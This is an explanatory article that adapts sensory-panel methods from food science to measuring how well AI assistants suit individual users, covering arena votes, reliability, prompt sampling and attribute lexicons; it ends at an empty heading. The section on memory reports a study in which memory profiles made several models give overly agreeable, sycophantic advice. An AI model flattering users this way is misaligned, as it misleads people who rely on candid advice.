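# Measuring how well an AI assistant fits an individual: methods from sensory panels

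## What sensory panels measure and why assistants pose the same problem

Sensory evaluation is the branch of food and consumer science that measures how people perceive products and how much they like them. It developed in companies that had to decide whether to sell a new soup or a cheaper biscuit, using evidence from people with different palates. Finding out which AI assistant suits whom is difficult for similar reasons, because people prefer different assistants and their reports are subjective and vary from one occasion to the next. The aim is to measure individual fit, which is how well an assistant's behaviour suits a particular person on the tasks they bring to it.

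Suppose two tenants, Marta and Daniel, read the same two answers to a question about a landlord who refuses to return a deposit. One answer is eighty words long, with advice to send a letter that sets a two-week deadline. The other is four hundred words long and includes a question about what the lease says, a warning that the law varies from place to place, and several options. Marta prefers the short answer and Daniel prefers the long one.

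We can't conclude much about either person's taste in assistants from these two choices until someone has checked several possibilities. Marta might choose differently tomorrow, or might have chosen differently if the long answer had come first. Both people might give "clear" as their reason and mean different things by it. Each has also seen only one answer from each assistant, which might have written something quite different on a second try.

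### Describing and liking

Sensory scientists split the work between two groups of people. In *Overview of Sensory Evaluation*, Lawless (2013) gives as the field's "central dogma" that the test must match the question, and adds that the question also determines who should take the test. To describe products, a company uses a panel of assessors, typically 8 to 12 people, who practise on examples until they use the same words and scales in the same way. They then score how strongly each product shows each of a set of attributes, which are defined, scorable qualities such as bitterness. The panel leader checks the assessors' scores as one would check an instrument. This method is called descriptive analysis. A sample ballot that Lawless prints for peanut butter has nineteen scales, from visible oil to melting rate, and none measures how much the assessor likes the peanut butter.

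A different and larger group rates liking, usually 100 or more consumers per product. They must regularly use that kind of product, but their palates aren't tested. They commonly answer on a nine-point scale from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely". Both groups work blind, with random three-digit codes in place of product names, and each person judges alone.

*Sensory Panel Performance Evaluation* (2021), a review of ways to check panels, observes that trained assessors cannot say which product is best, although managers would often like to ask them and skip the second group. Ares and Varela, in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*, find wide consensus on two reasons. Training teaches assessors to leave their preferences out, and about ten people could never represent a market. The way panels learn their words is another reason. Heymann, King and Hopfer, in *Classical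 Descriptive Analysis*, accept a term only if the panel leader can make a reference sample that fixes what it refers to, which allows "green vegetable" but rules out "yummy". A leader could perhaps train twelve people to agree on which soup is the yummiest, but that would remove the differences between people that a liking test is meant to find.

The opposite rule, against asking consumers to describe products, has much weaker support. Lawless thinks it pointless to ask untrained people about an attribute like astringency, which panels often have to learn from examples. Ares and Varela disagree, citing a study of vanilla milk desserts. Most individual consumers in the study could not use an intensity scale to show how the textures differed, but when averaged across consumers, the scores separated the samples much as a trained panel's did. The Society of Sensory Professionals' *Recommendations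 for Publications Containing Sensory Data* (2018) also allows consumers to rate intensity where a study needs less detail, but says trained descriptive panelists "should never be used" to determine liking.

Averaging over people made the consumers' descriptions usable in the milk-dessert study, but it can't help when the subject is one person. If Marta complains that an assistant "hedges too much", her complaint is good evidence that something put her off, but rather poor evidence of how much the assistant hedged. Trained assessors could score two answers for hedging, length and directness without saying which they prefer, and Marta, in the role of the consumer, could choose between them without explaining why. Over enough answers, the scores and her choices together might show that she tends to reject heavily hedged answers, which someone could then test on an assistant she has never tried.

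### How the panel became an instrument

In the early twentieth century, food and drink companies relied on professional tasters, who described and graded a product in a single judgment. Wine scoring continued to combine the two for a long time. *A personal history of sensory science* (Heymann, 2019) describes the 20-point scorecard that Maynard Amerine created at the University of California, Davis, which gave high marks to a wine that was free from defects and "true to type".

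In the early 1950s, David Peryam's group at a US Army food institute in Chicago built the nine-point scale to measure how much soldiers liked their rations. Heymann reports that the group considered eleven points but dropped the idea because eleven categories would not fit neatly across a sheet of typing paper.

Difference tests could show that people could tell two products apart, and liking tests could show which one they preferred, but neither could show how the products differed. Chemists at the consulting firm Arthur D. Little addressed this with the Flavor Profile, which the historian Berenstein dates to 1949 in *Flavor Consulting at Arthur D. Little, Inc*. A thoroughly trained panel named every aroma, taste and aftertaste in a product and agreed as a group on the strength of each. Because the scale included a non-numeric symbol, nobody could run statistics on the results or compare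 one panel with another. A single agreed score also conceals whether one confident member persuaded the others.

Herbert Stone and Joel Sidel, then at the Stanford Research Institute, removed both obstacles in Quantitative Descriptive Analysis, which they published with colleagues in 1974. Panels still chose their words in group discussion, but each assessor now scored alone on a line scale and scored each sample several times (four to six in the original papers, usually three today). Researchers could use the repeated scores to check whether an assessor was consistent, and the separate scores to check whether she agreed with the rest of the panel. Later in the 1970s, Gail Civille's Spectrum method replaced each panel's own vocabulary with general word lists and fixed scales.

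The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has since adopted this idea in its standards. *Sensory analysis* (2023), on selecting and training assessors, describes a panel as a true "measuring instrument". *Sensory analysis* (2021), on descriptive panels, defines performance as the ability to make "reliable and valid attribute assessments". ISO also separates this work from tests of liking, which have their own standard, *Sensory analysis* (2014).

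Not everyone accepts the word "instrument". Ares and Varela argue that people cannot really behave as one, because their scores depend on the design of the test, the setting and the assessor's state on the day. Lawless and Heymann, in the preface to their textbook, call people "notoriously variable" and hard to calibrate. The label makes most sense as an obligation to check a panel before trusting its scores, as one would check an instrument. Researchers often skip this step; the 2021 review cites a literature survey in which only 20% of papers used any tool to measure their panel's performance.

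### What an arena vote records

Arena, a website formerly called LMArena, already does the liking half of this work for AI assistants on a huge scale. A user types any prompt, receives responses from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and it excludes any vote cast after that point from the ranking, according to Contrary Research's profile of the company. A sensory scientist would recognise this as a blind paired preference test, though an unusual one because each participant chooses the prompt. LMArena described the preferences it collects as "subjective, diverse, and complex".

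The site then pools the votes into a leaderboard, a single ranking of assistants computed from many people's choices. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model for this, because it is well proven for paired comparisons, quick to compute and easy to extend. The model gives each assistant one number, its strength, and predicts every contest from the difference between two strengths. On the chess-style scale that leaderboards print, with strengths $R_i$ and $R_j$, the formula is

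$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

Two assistants of equal strength each have a probability of one half of winning a vote, and a gap of 400 points gives the stronger one odds of ten to one. The predictions depend only on the gaps, so adding 100 points to every assistant's strength would not change them. A computer finds the strengths by searching for the values that make the observed votes most probable.

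The November edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of the standings, had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place with 1527 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 22nd with 1488. The gap is 39 points, so

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-39/400}} \approx 0.56$$

A gap of 21 places on the leaderboard corresponds to a predicted split of 56 votes to 44. The 44 votes are the interesting ones, because the model behind the prediction does not explain why those voters preferred the lower-ranked assistant.

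### Three sources of disagreement

Some of them may simply have wavered. A person who sees the same pair twice will not always choose the same response, and Lawless warns of a bias towards whichever item comes first, which is why testers balance the order. Testers can measure this noise by asking the same person again.

Others may have read a word differently. In one of Heymann and colleagues' wine panels, several members agreed that a sample smelled "Woody". When the panel leader produced a reference sample made with oak chips, they argued, because some of them had used the word to mean the smell of debris on a forest floor. People can also use different words for the same smell. One assessor held out for "Violets" against a majority for "Blackberry Jam" until he smelled both references and found that he had meant jam. Arena voters choose the "better" response, which one voter may take to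 mean more accurate and another may take to mean more pleasant to read. Asking them again would only produce the same answers, so they need a definition or, better, an example.

Once people are consistent and understand each other, any remaining disagreement is a matter of taste, not an error to correct. For example, Marta wants an assistant to tell her what to do, while Daniel wants to see the options.

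A pooled strength cannot show whether individual voters are undecided or whether they disagree with each other. Every voter might pick Gemini 4 Carbon over Kimi K3 56 times in 100, or 56% of voters might always pick Gemini and 44% always pick Kimi. Both cases produce the same expected vote and the same strengths. In the first case, nobody loses by using Gemini, the leader, but in the second, nearly half the voters would be better served by Kimi, which is in 22nd place.

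Statisticians have a measure for how much of the variation in a set of scores is worth taking seriously. Reliability is the share that comes from real differences and not from error:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of real differences}}{\text{variance of real differences} + \text{variance of error}}$$

If users' liking scores for a response have a variance of 4, and repeated ratings of that response by the same user have a variance of 1, the reliability is (4 − 1)/4, or 3/4. Which variance counts as error depends on the question. A company estimating the average liking for its product treats differences between people as part of the error and uses a bigger sample to average them out. When measuring individual fit, those differences belong in the numerator.

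Validity, as distinct from reliability, is whether a number measures what it is supposed to measure. A word count is perfectly reliable, but it would be a bad measure of how thorough an answer is. Arena's strengths are quite precise. In the September edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the top model, Claude Fable 5, had 1507 points with a margin of ±5 from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a margin of ±4 from 72,099 votes. These scores are a good measure of how a typical Arena voter chooses on a typical Arena prompt. Their validity as a measure of which assistant suits Marta is doubtful, and another fifty thousand votes from strangers would not improve it.

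### Where the comparison with food is weak

A panel leader can serve everyone the same amount of the same soup at the same temperature. Some products, such as snack chips, vary naturally, but within limits the tester knows. An assistant chooses its words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce a concise answer once and a rambling one minutes later. Marta voted for a single response. Finding out which assistant she prefers takes several responses from each, and the variation among those responses adds to the inconsistency in her own judgments.

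The prompts are a harder problem. In most consumer tests everybody tastes the same things, so their scores are comparable. Individual fit, however, concerns the tasks a person actually brings, and we learn little from Marta's tenancy dispute about how well an assistant suits Daniel, who may mostly want help with spreadsheets. Fixed prompts make people comparable but require them to judge answers to somebody else's problems. Personal prompts are realistic but don't show whether two users differ in taste or only in what they asked. Food researchers face a milder version of this choice with home-use tests, which Lawless rates as more realistic and more expensive than tests at a central site. It is milder because the product stays the same when people take it home.

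The largest difference is that liking is a weaker guide to the quality of an assistant than to that of a soup. A consumer can hardly be wrong about whether she enjoys a soup, which Lawless describes as an immediate "yum or yuck" reaction. But Marta may love an answer about the deposit letter because it is short and confident, even though it misstates the law. Food can also do harm, but a laboratory can test a batch for contamination before any panel tastes it. An assistant's errors vary from one response to the next, so nobody can clear it once and then ask only about liking. Accuracy and safety need separate checks by people or tools able to recognise a false or dangerous answer, and a high liking score should not make up for failing them.

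## Choosing the prompts, the responses and the conditions of judging

In a food test, the sample is whatever the panel leader pours into the cup. With an AI assistant, the tester has to choose what to treat as the sample. Marta could judge one response, such as the eighty words about her deposit, or a whole conversation. She could judge a model as its developer supplies it, or the same model with her instructions and a memory of her earlier chats. The choice can change which assistant does better, so the tester should make it before collecting any judgments.

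### What the user is judging

Turning on memory can by itself change how assistants compare. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 queries each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without material from those chats, and used another language model to classify whether each reply found any fault with the user. When the models had a memory profile, a short summary of facts about the user, overly agreeable advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. A tester who compared Gemini and GPT 5.1 with memory off might therefore find them equally blunt, while Marta, who leaves it on, might find Gemini less blunt.

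*TurnWise* (2026) found that replying well in a conversation is a distinct skill from answering single prompts well, so votes on single responses are a poor substitute for votes on conversations. Its benchmark compares a model's reply in a conversation with the same model's reply to an equivalent single prompt. If the conversational reply wins less than half the time, the model does worse in conversation than its general ability would predict.

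Longer use can also change what people like. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the first session they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Their ratings of helpfulness did not differ between warm and cold versions throughout the month. A single session would therefore overstate how much people enjoy a warm assistant in the long run, but it would probably not distort a comparison of helpfulness.

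The same experiment also tested memory by giving some versions access to the participant's earlier chats, but this made no difference to the ratings. That is slightly at odds with the result of Jain and colleagues, though the two groups used different models and measured different things. Memory may change a response in ways that users don't notice or don't mind, which is one more reason to score attributes separately from liking.

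To measure individual fit, the tester should judge the assistant as the person would really use it, including its memory and any standing instructions. Instructions matter a good deal. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) predict that Gemini 2.5 Pro with a note of the user's tastes would beat the plain version 68% of the time. A bare model is the right choice for comparing developers' models. In either case, the tester should record the model version, instructions, memory and tools, because changing any of them makes a new product.

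### Common prompts and personal prompts

Researchers can compare people's preferences when everyone judges responses to the same prompts, but the test is more realistic when people use their own. Arena uses only people's own prompts, and each prompt in its data receives one vote. Nobody can tell from that one vote whether the voter has unusual taste or the prompt happened to suit one model.

Fradkin and colleagues audited repeated responses and found that differences between prompts accounted for 44% of the variation in how appealing the responses were, while differences between models accounted for only 7.4%. If Marta rates answers about tenancy law and Daniel rates answers about spreadsheets, their ratings will mostly reflect the subjects. Having each person choose between two answers to the same prompt removes the effect of the prompt, but not the advantage a particular model has on a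 particular prompt, which accounted for another 24% of the variation.

Common prompts are better for finding out whether people differ in taste, and personal prompts are better for advising one person which assistant to use. A study of individual fit needs both, and a tester can connect them by asking some users to judge answers to each other's prompts. Suppose Daniel picks long answers to his own spreadsheet questions but short ones to Marta's question about her tenancy dispute. His preference for long answers then depends at least partly on the task. If he picks the long answer to her question too, the preference looks more like taste, although he may read less carefully than Marta, whose deposit is at stake.

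Users should supply their own prompts before they see any of the assistants' answers, preferably by copying recent requests from their history. Someone who invents prompts during the test may drift towards tasks that a favourite assistant does well.

### What vibe-testing adds

Many people already test assistants on their own prompts. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, studied this habit, which practitioners call vibe-testing. They surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all technical people who used AI every day. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested a model and 86% had used one that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When asked how they judged outputs, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their workflow.

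The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. Language models extracted each case in which an author had tried something specific and judged the result, and the researchers corrected the extracts by hand. From these cases they derived seven input dimensions, which describe what people choose to test:

- the type of task
- its complexity
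- the real-world context in the prompt
- the role or audience it sets
- how much it leaves unstated
- how tight its constraints are
- whether it comes with reference material

Eleven output dimensions describe how people judge the answer: the comparison setup, correctness, clarity, cognitive load (how tiring the answer is to follow), tone, workflow fit, friction, handling of ambiguity, reliability, trustworthiness and how human the assistant seems. The list is a good source of candidate attributes, but it comes from selected examples, so it is not evidence of how common each one is.

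Itzhak and colleagues then tested whether personal prompts change which model wins. They wrote four profiles of programmers: a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. A language model rewrote standard coding problems as each programmer might have asked them. The researchers also made control versions that changed the wording without adding anything personal. Two models answered each version, and language models judged the two answers from the profiled programmer's point of view, once in each order. If only one program worked, it won. Otherwise the judges' verdicts on seven dimensions, weighted according to the profile, decided the winner.

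The table gives the first model's win rate (the share of comparisons it won) on the original prompts and then on the personalised ones.

| Pair | Beginner | Intermediate | Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 v. GPT-OSS-20B | 0.03 → 0.77 | 0.01 → 0.55 | 0.08 → 0.43 | 0.91 → 0.58 |
| GPT-5.1 v. GPT-4o | 0.09 → 0.94 | 0.16 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.88 → 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro v. Gemma 3 4B | 0.48 → 0.93 | 0.53 → 0.90 | 0.48 → 0.97 | 0.66 → 0.70 |
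| Qwen3-32B v. Qwen3-14B | 0.54 → 0.54 | 0.62 → 0.67 | 0.53 → 0.62 | 0.38 → 0.54 |

The control versions never changed a win rate by more than 0.08 from the original. For the beginner in the first pair, the change was 0.06.

A beginner rejected GPT-5.1 in favor of GPT-OSS-20B, a small and much weaker open-weight model, 97 times in 100. Correctness had little to do with this, since both models solved roughly nine in ten of the original problems. GPT-5.1 tended to give a concise solution, whereas GPT-OSS-20B explained its solutions as a tutor would. GPT-5.1 won most of the comparisons once the prompt mentioned a beginner, which the original prompt had not done. The original test had measured each model's default style, which matters less to a user who says what they need.

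The researchers simulated the users, including the beginner, from profiles and used language models as judges. GPT-5.1 also rewrote the prompts and was one of the judges in contests it competed in. When the researchers left out judges that were also contestants, the beginner's figure on personalised prompts held at 0.72, but the advanced developer's fell from 0.58 to 0.40. When another model rewrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 no longer judged, the beginner's win rate rose from 0.04 to only 0.40, which closes much of the gap but doesn't change the winner. These checks support the direction of the effect more than its size.

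Six graduate students checked 32 of the comparisons. They agreed with the machine judges 89% of the time on the original prompts, but agreement was low on the eight personalised ones, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. The human check therefore supports the method only on the original prompts, where support matters least. The rewrites also changed length, context and constraints together, so it is unclear which change affected the judgments. Repeating the study with real users and prompts from their own histories would resolve most of these uncertainties.

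### How much a single response can tell

Even with the right prompt, Marta's vote depends on which answer the assistant happened to write that time. Testers call each attempt a draw. Fradkin and colleagues measured the variation between draws by having nine models answer 497 prompts five times each, which gave 22,334 usable responses. They scored these with a statistical model of the average Arena voter's tastes, estimated from earlier votes, instead of showing them to people.

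The scores are in logits, a unit of log odds. If one response has probability $p$ of beating another, the difference between them is $d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ logits, and conversely

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

This is the leaderboard's formula with the gap measured in logits instead of points. A gap of 400 points equals $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 logits, so the 39-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3 is about 0.22 logits.

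Each response's score is a sum of parts:

$$V_{pmr} = \mu + a_m + b_p + c_{pm} + e_{pmr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ the general advantage of model $m$, $b_p$ the effect of prompt $p$ on all models, $c_{pm}$ the additional advantage of model $m$ on prompt $p$, and $e_{pmr}$ the random variation of draw $r$. The standard deviation was 0.54 logits for $c_{pm}$ and 0.56 for $e_{pmr}$. A response with $e_{pmr}$ one standard deviation above average would beat the model's typical response to the same prompt about 64% of the time.

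The reliability of a single draw is therefore

$$\frac{0.54^2}{0.54^2 + 0.56^2} \approx 0.48$$

When a model appears to do especially well on a prompt, judging by a single response, more than half of that apparent advantage is luck. The researchers picked the best of the nine models on each prompt using one response from each. On 69% of prompts, they picked the model that also had the best average over the remaining responses.

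Averaging helps because lucky and unlucky draws partly cancel. If each draw has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and the errors are independent, the sum of $n$ errors has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/n$. With $\tau^2$ for the variance of the special advantage, the reliability of an average of $n$ draws is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

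Two draws give 0.65, three give 0.74 and five give 0.82. These figures describe the average voter. For someone with a strong taste for short answers, draws that vary in length would vary more in appeal, and the person's own inconsistency would add further variation.

It doesn't follow that a tester should always collect five draws. If the aim is to learn how well an assistant suits Marta in general, its luck on particular prompts needs averaging out as well. Suppose she can judge $N$ responses from an assistant, spread over $N/n$ prompts with $n$ draws each. The variance of the average is then

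$$\frac{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}{N/n} = \frac{n\tau^2 + \sigma^2}{N}$$

which is smallest when $n$ is 1. Twelve prompts with one draw each give a standard error of 0.22 logits, while four prompts with three draws each give 0.31. New prompts are a better use of her time than new draws, unless she sends the same request every week or wants to know how erratic the assistant is.

The tester can also include a hidden duplicate, showing the user the same two texts again later without warning. If the user changes her mind, the assistants can't be the cause, because neither text has changed.

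### Names, order and fatigue

People also respond to what they know about a product. Guinard, Uotani and Schlich (2001), in *Internal and external mapping of preferences for commercial lager beers*, had 170 consumers taste 24 lagers blind, then again with the brand and price shown. Liking changed significantly, most among people in their twenties. Since the blind tasting always came first, practice could account for some of the change. The study also can't separate the effect of the brand from that of the price.

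Labels affect judgments of AI text in much the same way. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 participants rated advice labelled as human or AI, sometimes falsely. Advice labelled as human averaged 3.91 for quality, and advice labelled as AI averaged 3.60. But the texts the language model actually wrote averaged 4.05, higher than the 3.46 for texts written by people. The label shifted ratings by about half as much as the true source did, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two good assistants that are close in quality.

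To blind the comparison, the tester should hide both assistants' names, remove any sentence in which an assistant identifies itself, use the same fonts and layout for both, and show the finished answers together so that speed doesn't reveal which assistant wrote which. Lists and headings should stay, because they are part of the product. Regular users may still recognise a style, so it is worth asking them at the end to guess which assistant wrote each answer. Names and prices also matter to someone choosing a subscription, so a second round after the blind one, with the names visible, can show how much they change the choice.

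An answer's position seems to matter little on average. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that appearing on the right raises an answer's chance of winning an Arena vote by half a percentage point (0.02 logits). But if Marta tends to favour the left-hand answer and Daniel the right, their habits cancel out on a leaderboard while still distorting each person's results. Each user should therefore see each assistant equally often on each side.

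When there are too many samples for one sitting, food testers use a balanced incomplete block design. Each person judges a subset of the samples, called a block. Across the blocks, each sample appears equally often, and each pair of samples appears together equally often. In the ISO standard on these designs, $t$ is the number of samples, $k$ is the number in each block, $b$ is the number of blocks, $r$ is how often each sample appears and $\lambda$ is how often each pair appears together. The total number of servings is $bk = tr$. The total number of pairings that include a given sample is $r(k-1) = \lambda(t-1)$.

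Seven assistants can be compared in seven blocks of three: 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356. Every assistant appears three times ($r = 3$), and every pair appears together once ($\lambda = 1$). Because $r$ is the same for every assistant, all the averages are equally precise, and because $\lambda$ is the same for every pair, all the comparisons are equally sensitive. In *Balanced incomplete block designs useful for consumer experimentation*, Wakeling and Buck (2001) list 127 such designs and mark those that also balance the serving order or divide neatly into sessions.

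The usual version of this design is meant to estimate averages over people. In Compusense's *Segmentation of BIB consumer liking of high-fatigue products* (2009), a sensory software company's summary of a wine study, more than 600 consumers each tasted 3 of 12 wines. That is plenty for estimating the average liking of each wine, but nobody's results cover the nine wines they didn't taste. According to ISO, people given small blocks also tend to exaggerate the differences between samples, because they see only part of the range. The standard also allows each person to work through all the blocks over time. The analyst can then separate the interaction between person and sample, which is what a study of individual fit is meant to measure.

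Fatigue limits how many comparisons a person can judge in one sitting. The graduate students in the vibe-testing study needed about an hour for 12 comparisons on seven dimensions. Just choosing the better response takes less thought, but people still have to read both. Responses in the Arena data average 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words, so most people need around five minutes to read a pair. Spreading the work over several days reduces fatigue but gives people practice. Compusense reports that by the third day most consumers behave like trained assessors, and that the advantage of the first sample shrinks.

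### A small design in numbers

A modest study of individual fit could compare three assistants in the configurations people normally use.

| Element | Number |
|---|---|
| Users | 60 |
| Assistants | 3, which make 3 pairs |
| Common prompts | 12 |
| Personal prompts | 12 per user |
| Draws per assistant on each common prompt | 5, of which a user sees one |
| Draws per assistant on each personal prompt | 1 |
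| Hidden duplicates | 6 per user |

Each user sees two of the three assistants on every prompt and chooses one response. This gives 24 comparisons per user, eight for each pair of assistants, with each assistant on the left in four of the eight. Half of the eight use common prompts. The tester rotates the pairs so that 20 users judge each pair on each common prompt, four for each of the five draws. The four users given the same draw read the same texts, so differences between their choices can't come from the draw.

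The six duplicates, two for each pair of assistants, appear again in a later session with the sides swapped. Each user makes 30 choices in three sessions of ten, each lasting about fifty minutes. The first session has only new comparisons, and the other two each have seven new comparisons and three duplicates. Across all users, this comes to 1,800 choices and 150 hours of reading.

Each response goes through a separate check for accuracy and safety before anyone reads it. If it fails, the tester records the failure against the assistant and draws a replacement. Without the record, the most error-prone assistant would gain the most from the replacements.

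Eight comparisons per pair can reveal only strong preferences. A user with no preference would choose the same assistant at least seven times out of eight in 7% of cases, so about 13 of the study's 180 combinations of user and pair would look lopsided by chance. A user who truly prefers one assistant four times in five would choose it at least seven times out of eight only about half the time. A mild preference, such as 56 to 44, would need about 280 comparisons to be two standard errors away from an even split, which is about 23 hours of reading for one person and one pair.

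## Building a shared vocabulary for assistant behaviour

The 1,800 choices in this design would show which assistants people prefer, but not what they like or dislike about the responses. Finding that out requires describing the responses in words that mean the same thing to everyone who uses them. Food panels build such a set of words, called a lexicon, before they score anything.

### From loose words to scales

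A panel begins by tasting a wide range of products, because people rarely think to mention a quality that never varies. The same is true of AI responses. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares two collections of votes whose participants were all told to start conversations about values. In PRISM, 21 models wrote the responses, which differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model would answer at all. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four deliberately diverse answers, which differed mainly in content. A panel that read only the second collection would have little reason to think of a word for refusing.

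Each assessor writes down words alone, so that a confident colleague can't shape the list. The group then merges the synonyms. Before two words are merged, the panel leader should look for a sample that is high on one and low on the other. A short response can ramble, for example, so "wordy" and "rambling" may need to stay separate. The final list can be much shorter than the first. MaryAnne Drake's team collected 240 terms for Cheddar cheese and kept 27.

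Next, the panel removes words of praise or blame, or replaces them with neutral words for the same quality, so that "long-winded" becomes "length". It defines each remaining word, explains how to judge it, and chooses reference samples to fix points on the scale. Finally, the assessors score each of several samples more than once. An attribute separates the samples if the scores for different samples differ by more than the repeated scores for the same one. If it doesn't, either the samples are alike in that respect or the assessors can't measure it.

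### A lexicon for plant-based meatballs

Talens, Lago and colleagues (2024), in *Development of the lexicon, trained panel validation and sensory profiling*, built a lexicon for ready-to-eat plant-based meatballs in tomato sauce. Their panel was eight employees of a Spanish food research centre, fewer than the twelve ISO recommends. It met for thirteen one-hour sessions over three months. The panellists tasted three commercial products, chose one as the reference, and wrote their words for it on sticky notes.

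The panel arrived at 14 attributes, four of which soon caused problems. Brightness was hard to assess because the judges dabbed the sauce off each meatball with a napkin, so they scored inner and outer colour instead. Nobody could explain how compactness differed from firmness or cohesiveness, so the panel dropped compactness and replaced cohesiveness with fragility. Flavour was too complex to score, so the panel settled on "taste", meaning meaty flavour. The Spanish word *sabor* added to the difficulty because it can mean either flavour or taste.

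The revised list also had 14 attributes. When the judges compared the commercial product with a new recipe, the attributes performed as follows.

| Result | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Separated the products, and judges agreed | odour, juiciness, taste, aftertaste, adherence |
| Separated the products, but judges disagreed | elasticity, pastiness, fat perception |
| Did not separate the products | inner colour, outer colour, firmness, fragility, chewiness, graininess |

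The six attributes in the last row may still be good ones, since two meatballs can be equally firm. But the judges had practised on a single product for seven sessions, so they couldn't find out earlier which words would distinguish the products. The definition of chewiness is also confusing, because a score of 1 means "very chewy", like black pudding, and 9 means "not very chewy", like tough meat. Judges could give opposite scores depending on whether they followed the words or the examples.

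The panel also mixed liking with description. The judges chose the reference product partly according to which one they liked most. Although the abstract describes a scale of intensity, the methods section describes a training scale that runs from "I dislike it extremely" to "I like it very much". On such a scale, a judge who enjoys soft meatballs might give a soft one a high score for firmness. Talens and colleagues conclude that the new recipe improved juiciness and taste. The panel scored it higher on both (5.7 against 1.7 for juiciness, 6.8 against 2.0 for taste), but only consumers can say whether that is an improvement.

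### Three ways to get the words

The meatball panel invented its own words, as panels do in Quantitative Descriptive Analysis. The table compares that approach with Spectrum and with free-choice profiling, which dates from 1984 and lets each person use their own vocabulary.

| | Quantitative Descriptive Analysis | Spectrum | Free-choice profiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the words | The panel, in discussion | Standard lists, which the panel adapts | Each person, alone |
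| What anchors the scale | Words at each end of a line; the panel learns its own way of using the line | Reference samples with fixed scores, shared across panels | Each person's own sense of weak and strong |
| Training | Several sessions with the product | The most, because assessors must learn the fixed references | Very little; people only need to use their own words consistently |

In Quantitative Descriptive Analysis, only the differences between products matter. A 6 from one panel might be a 4 from another, so researchers can't safely compare this year's assistants with last year's unless the same panel scores both. Spectrum's fixed references solve that problem, but a standard list of terms can miss new behaviours. A sensible compromise for AI assistants is to let a panel choose its own terms, as in Quantitative Descriptive Analysis, and then anchor them, as in Spectrum, with stored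 reference responses, which don't deteriorate as food samples do.

### Turning "too cautious" into hedging

Suppose several users complain that an assistant is "too cautious". A panel would drop "too", because it only means that these users wanted less of something. "Cautious" covers several behaviours. One user may mean that the assistant keeps saying "probably", another that it warns about risks, and a third that it sends people to a lawyer or refuses to answer. A response can firmly forbid something without saying "probably", so the panel would score hedging, warnings, referrals and refusals separately.

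Hedging could then be defined as the extent to which a response weakens its statements and advice by presenting them as uncertain or possibly inapplicable. On a scale from 0 to 10, a response scores 0 if it weakens none of its main statements, 5 if it weakens about half and 10 if it weakens all of them. The three reference responses below answer Marta's question about her deposit.

| Score | Reference response |
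|---|---|
| 0 | Write to your landlord and ask for the full deposit within fourteen days. The landlord has to return it or list the deductions. If the money doesn't arrive, file a small claim. Photographs of the empty flat will support your case. |
| 5 | Write to your landlord and ask for the full deposit within fourteen days. The landlord probably has to return it or list the deductions. If the money doesn't arrive, file a small claim. Photographs of the empty flat might support your case. |
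| 10 | You could perhaps write to your landlord and ask for the full deposit within fourteen days. The landlord probably has to return it or list the deductions. If the money doesn't arrive, a small claim may be possible. Photographs of the empty flat might support your case. |

All three give the same advice, and their lengths differ by at most six words, so an assessor can't mistake length for hedging.

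Conditions are the main borderline case. A condition is a hedge unless it tells the user what to do in a situation they can recognise. The first response contains an "if" but scores 0 because Marta will know whether the money has arrived. "This may depend on your circumstances" is a hedge because she can't act on it. A justified "probably" counts as much as a needless one, since someone else checks accuracy. If the assistant refuses outright, the assessor should write "not applicable" instead of 0, because there is no advice to weaken.

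People and language models diverge without these rules. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for measuring the "personality" of AI models. One of its traits is "makes more confident statements", roughly the reverse of hedging. Two of the researchers labelled pairs of responses. Where both thought the trait applied, they agreed on which response was more confident only 67% of the time, compared with 89% for "is more verbose". The researchers also had two language models compare GPT-5.1-Chat with GPT-4o. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive means more confident than GPT-4o, GPT-5.1-Chat scored −0.12 from Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels and 0.44 from Claude Haiku 4.5's. A definition with reference responses might bring such scores closer together, but this needs testing.

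"Helpful", like "yummy", can't have such a scale. The response with no hedging might be what Marta wants but annoy Daniel because he can't see the options, so a leader can't write a reference that deserves a 5 from both. The word also combines accuracy, length, tone and relevance, so a developer can't tell from a low score what to change. Worst of all, it would make any explanation of preferences circular, because "Marta prefers helpful responses" says little more than that she prefers the responses she prefers. "Which response was more helpful?" is still a good question for Marta herself, because it measures her liking.

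### Finding attributes automatically

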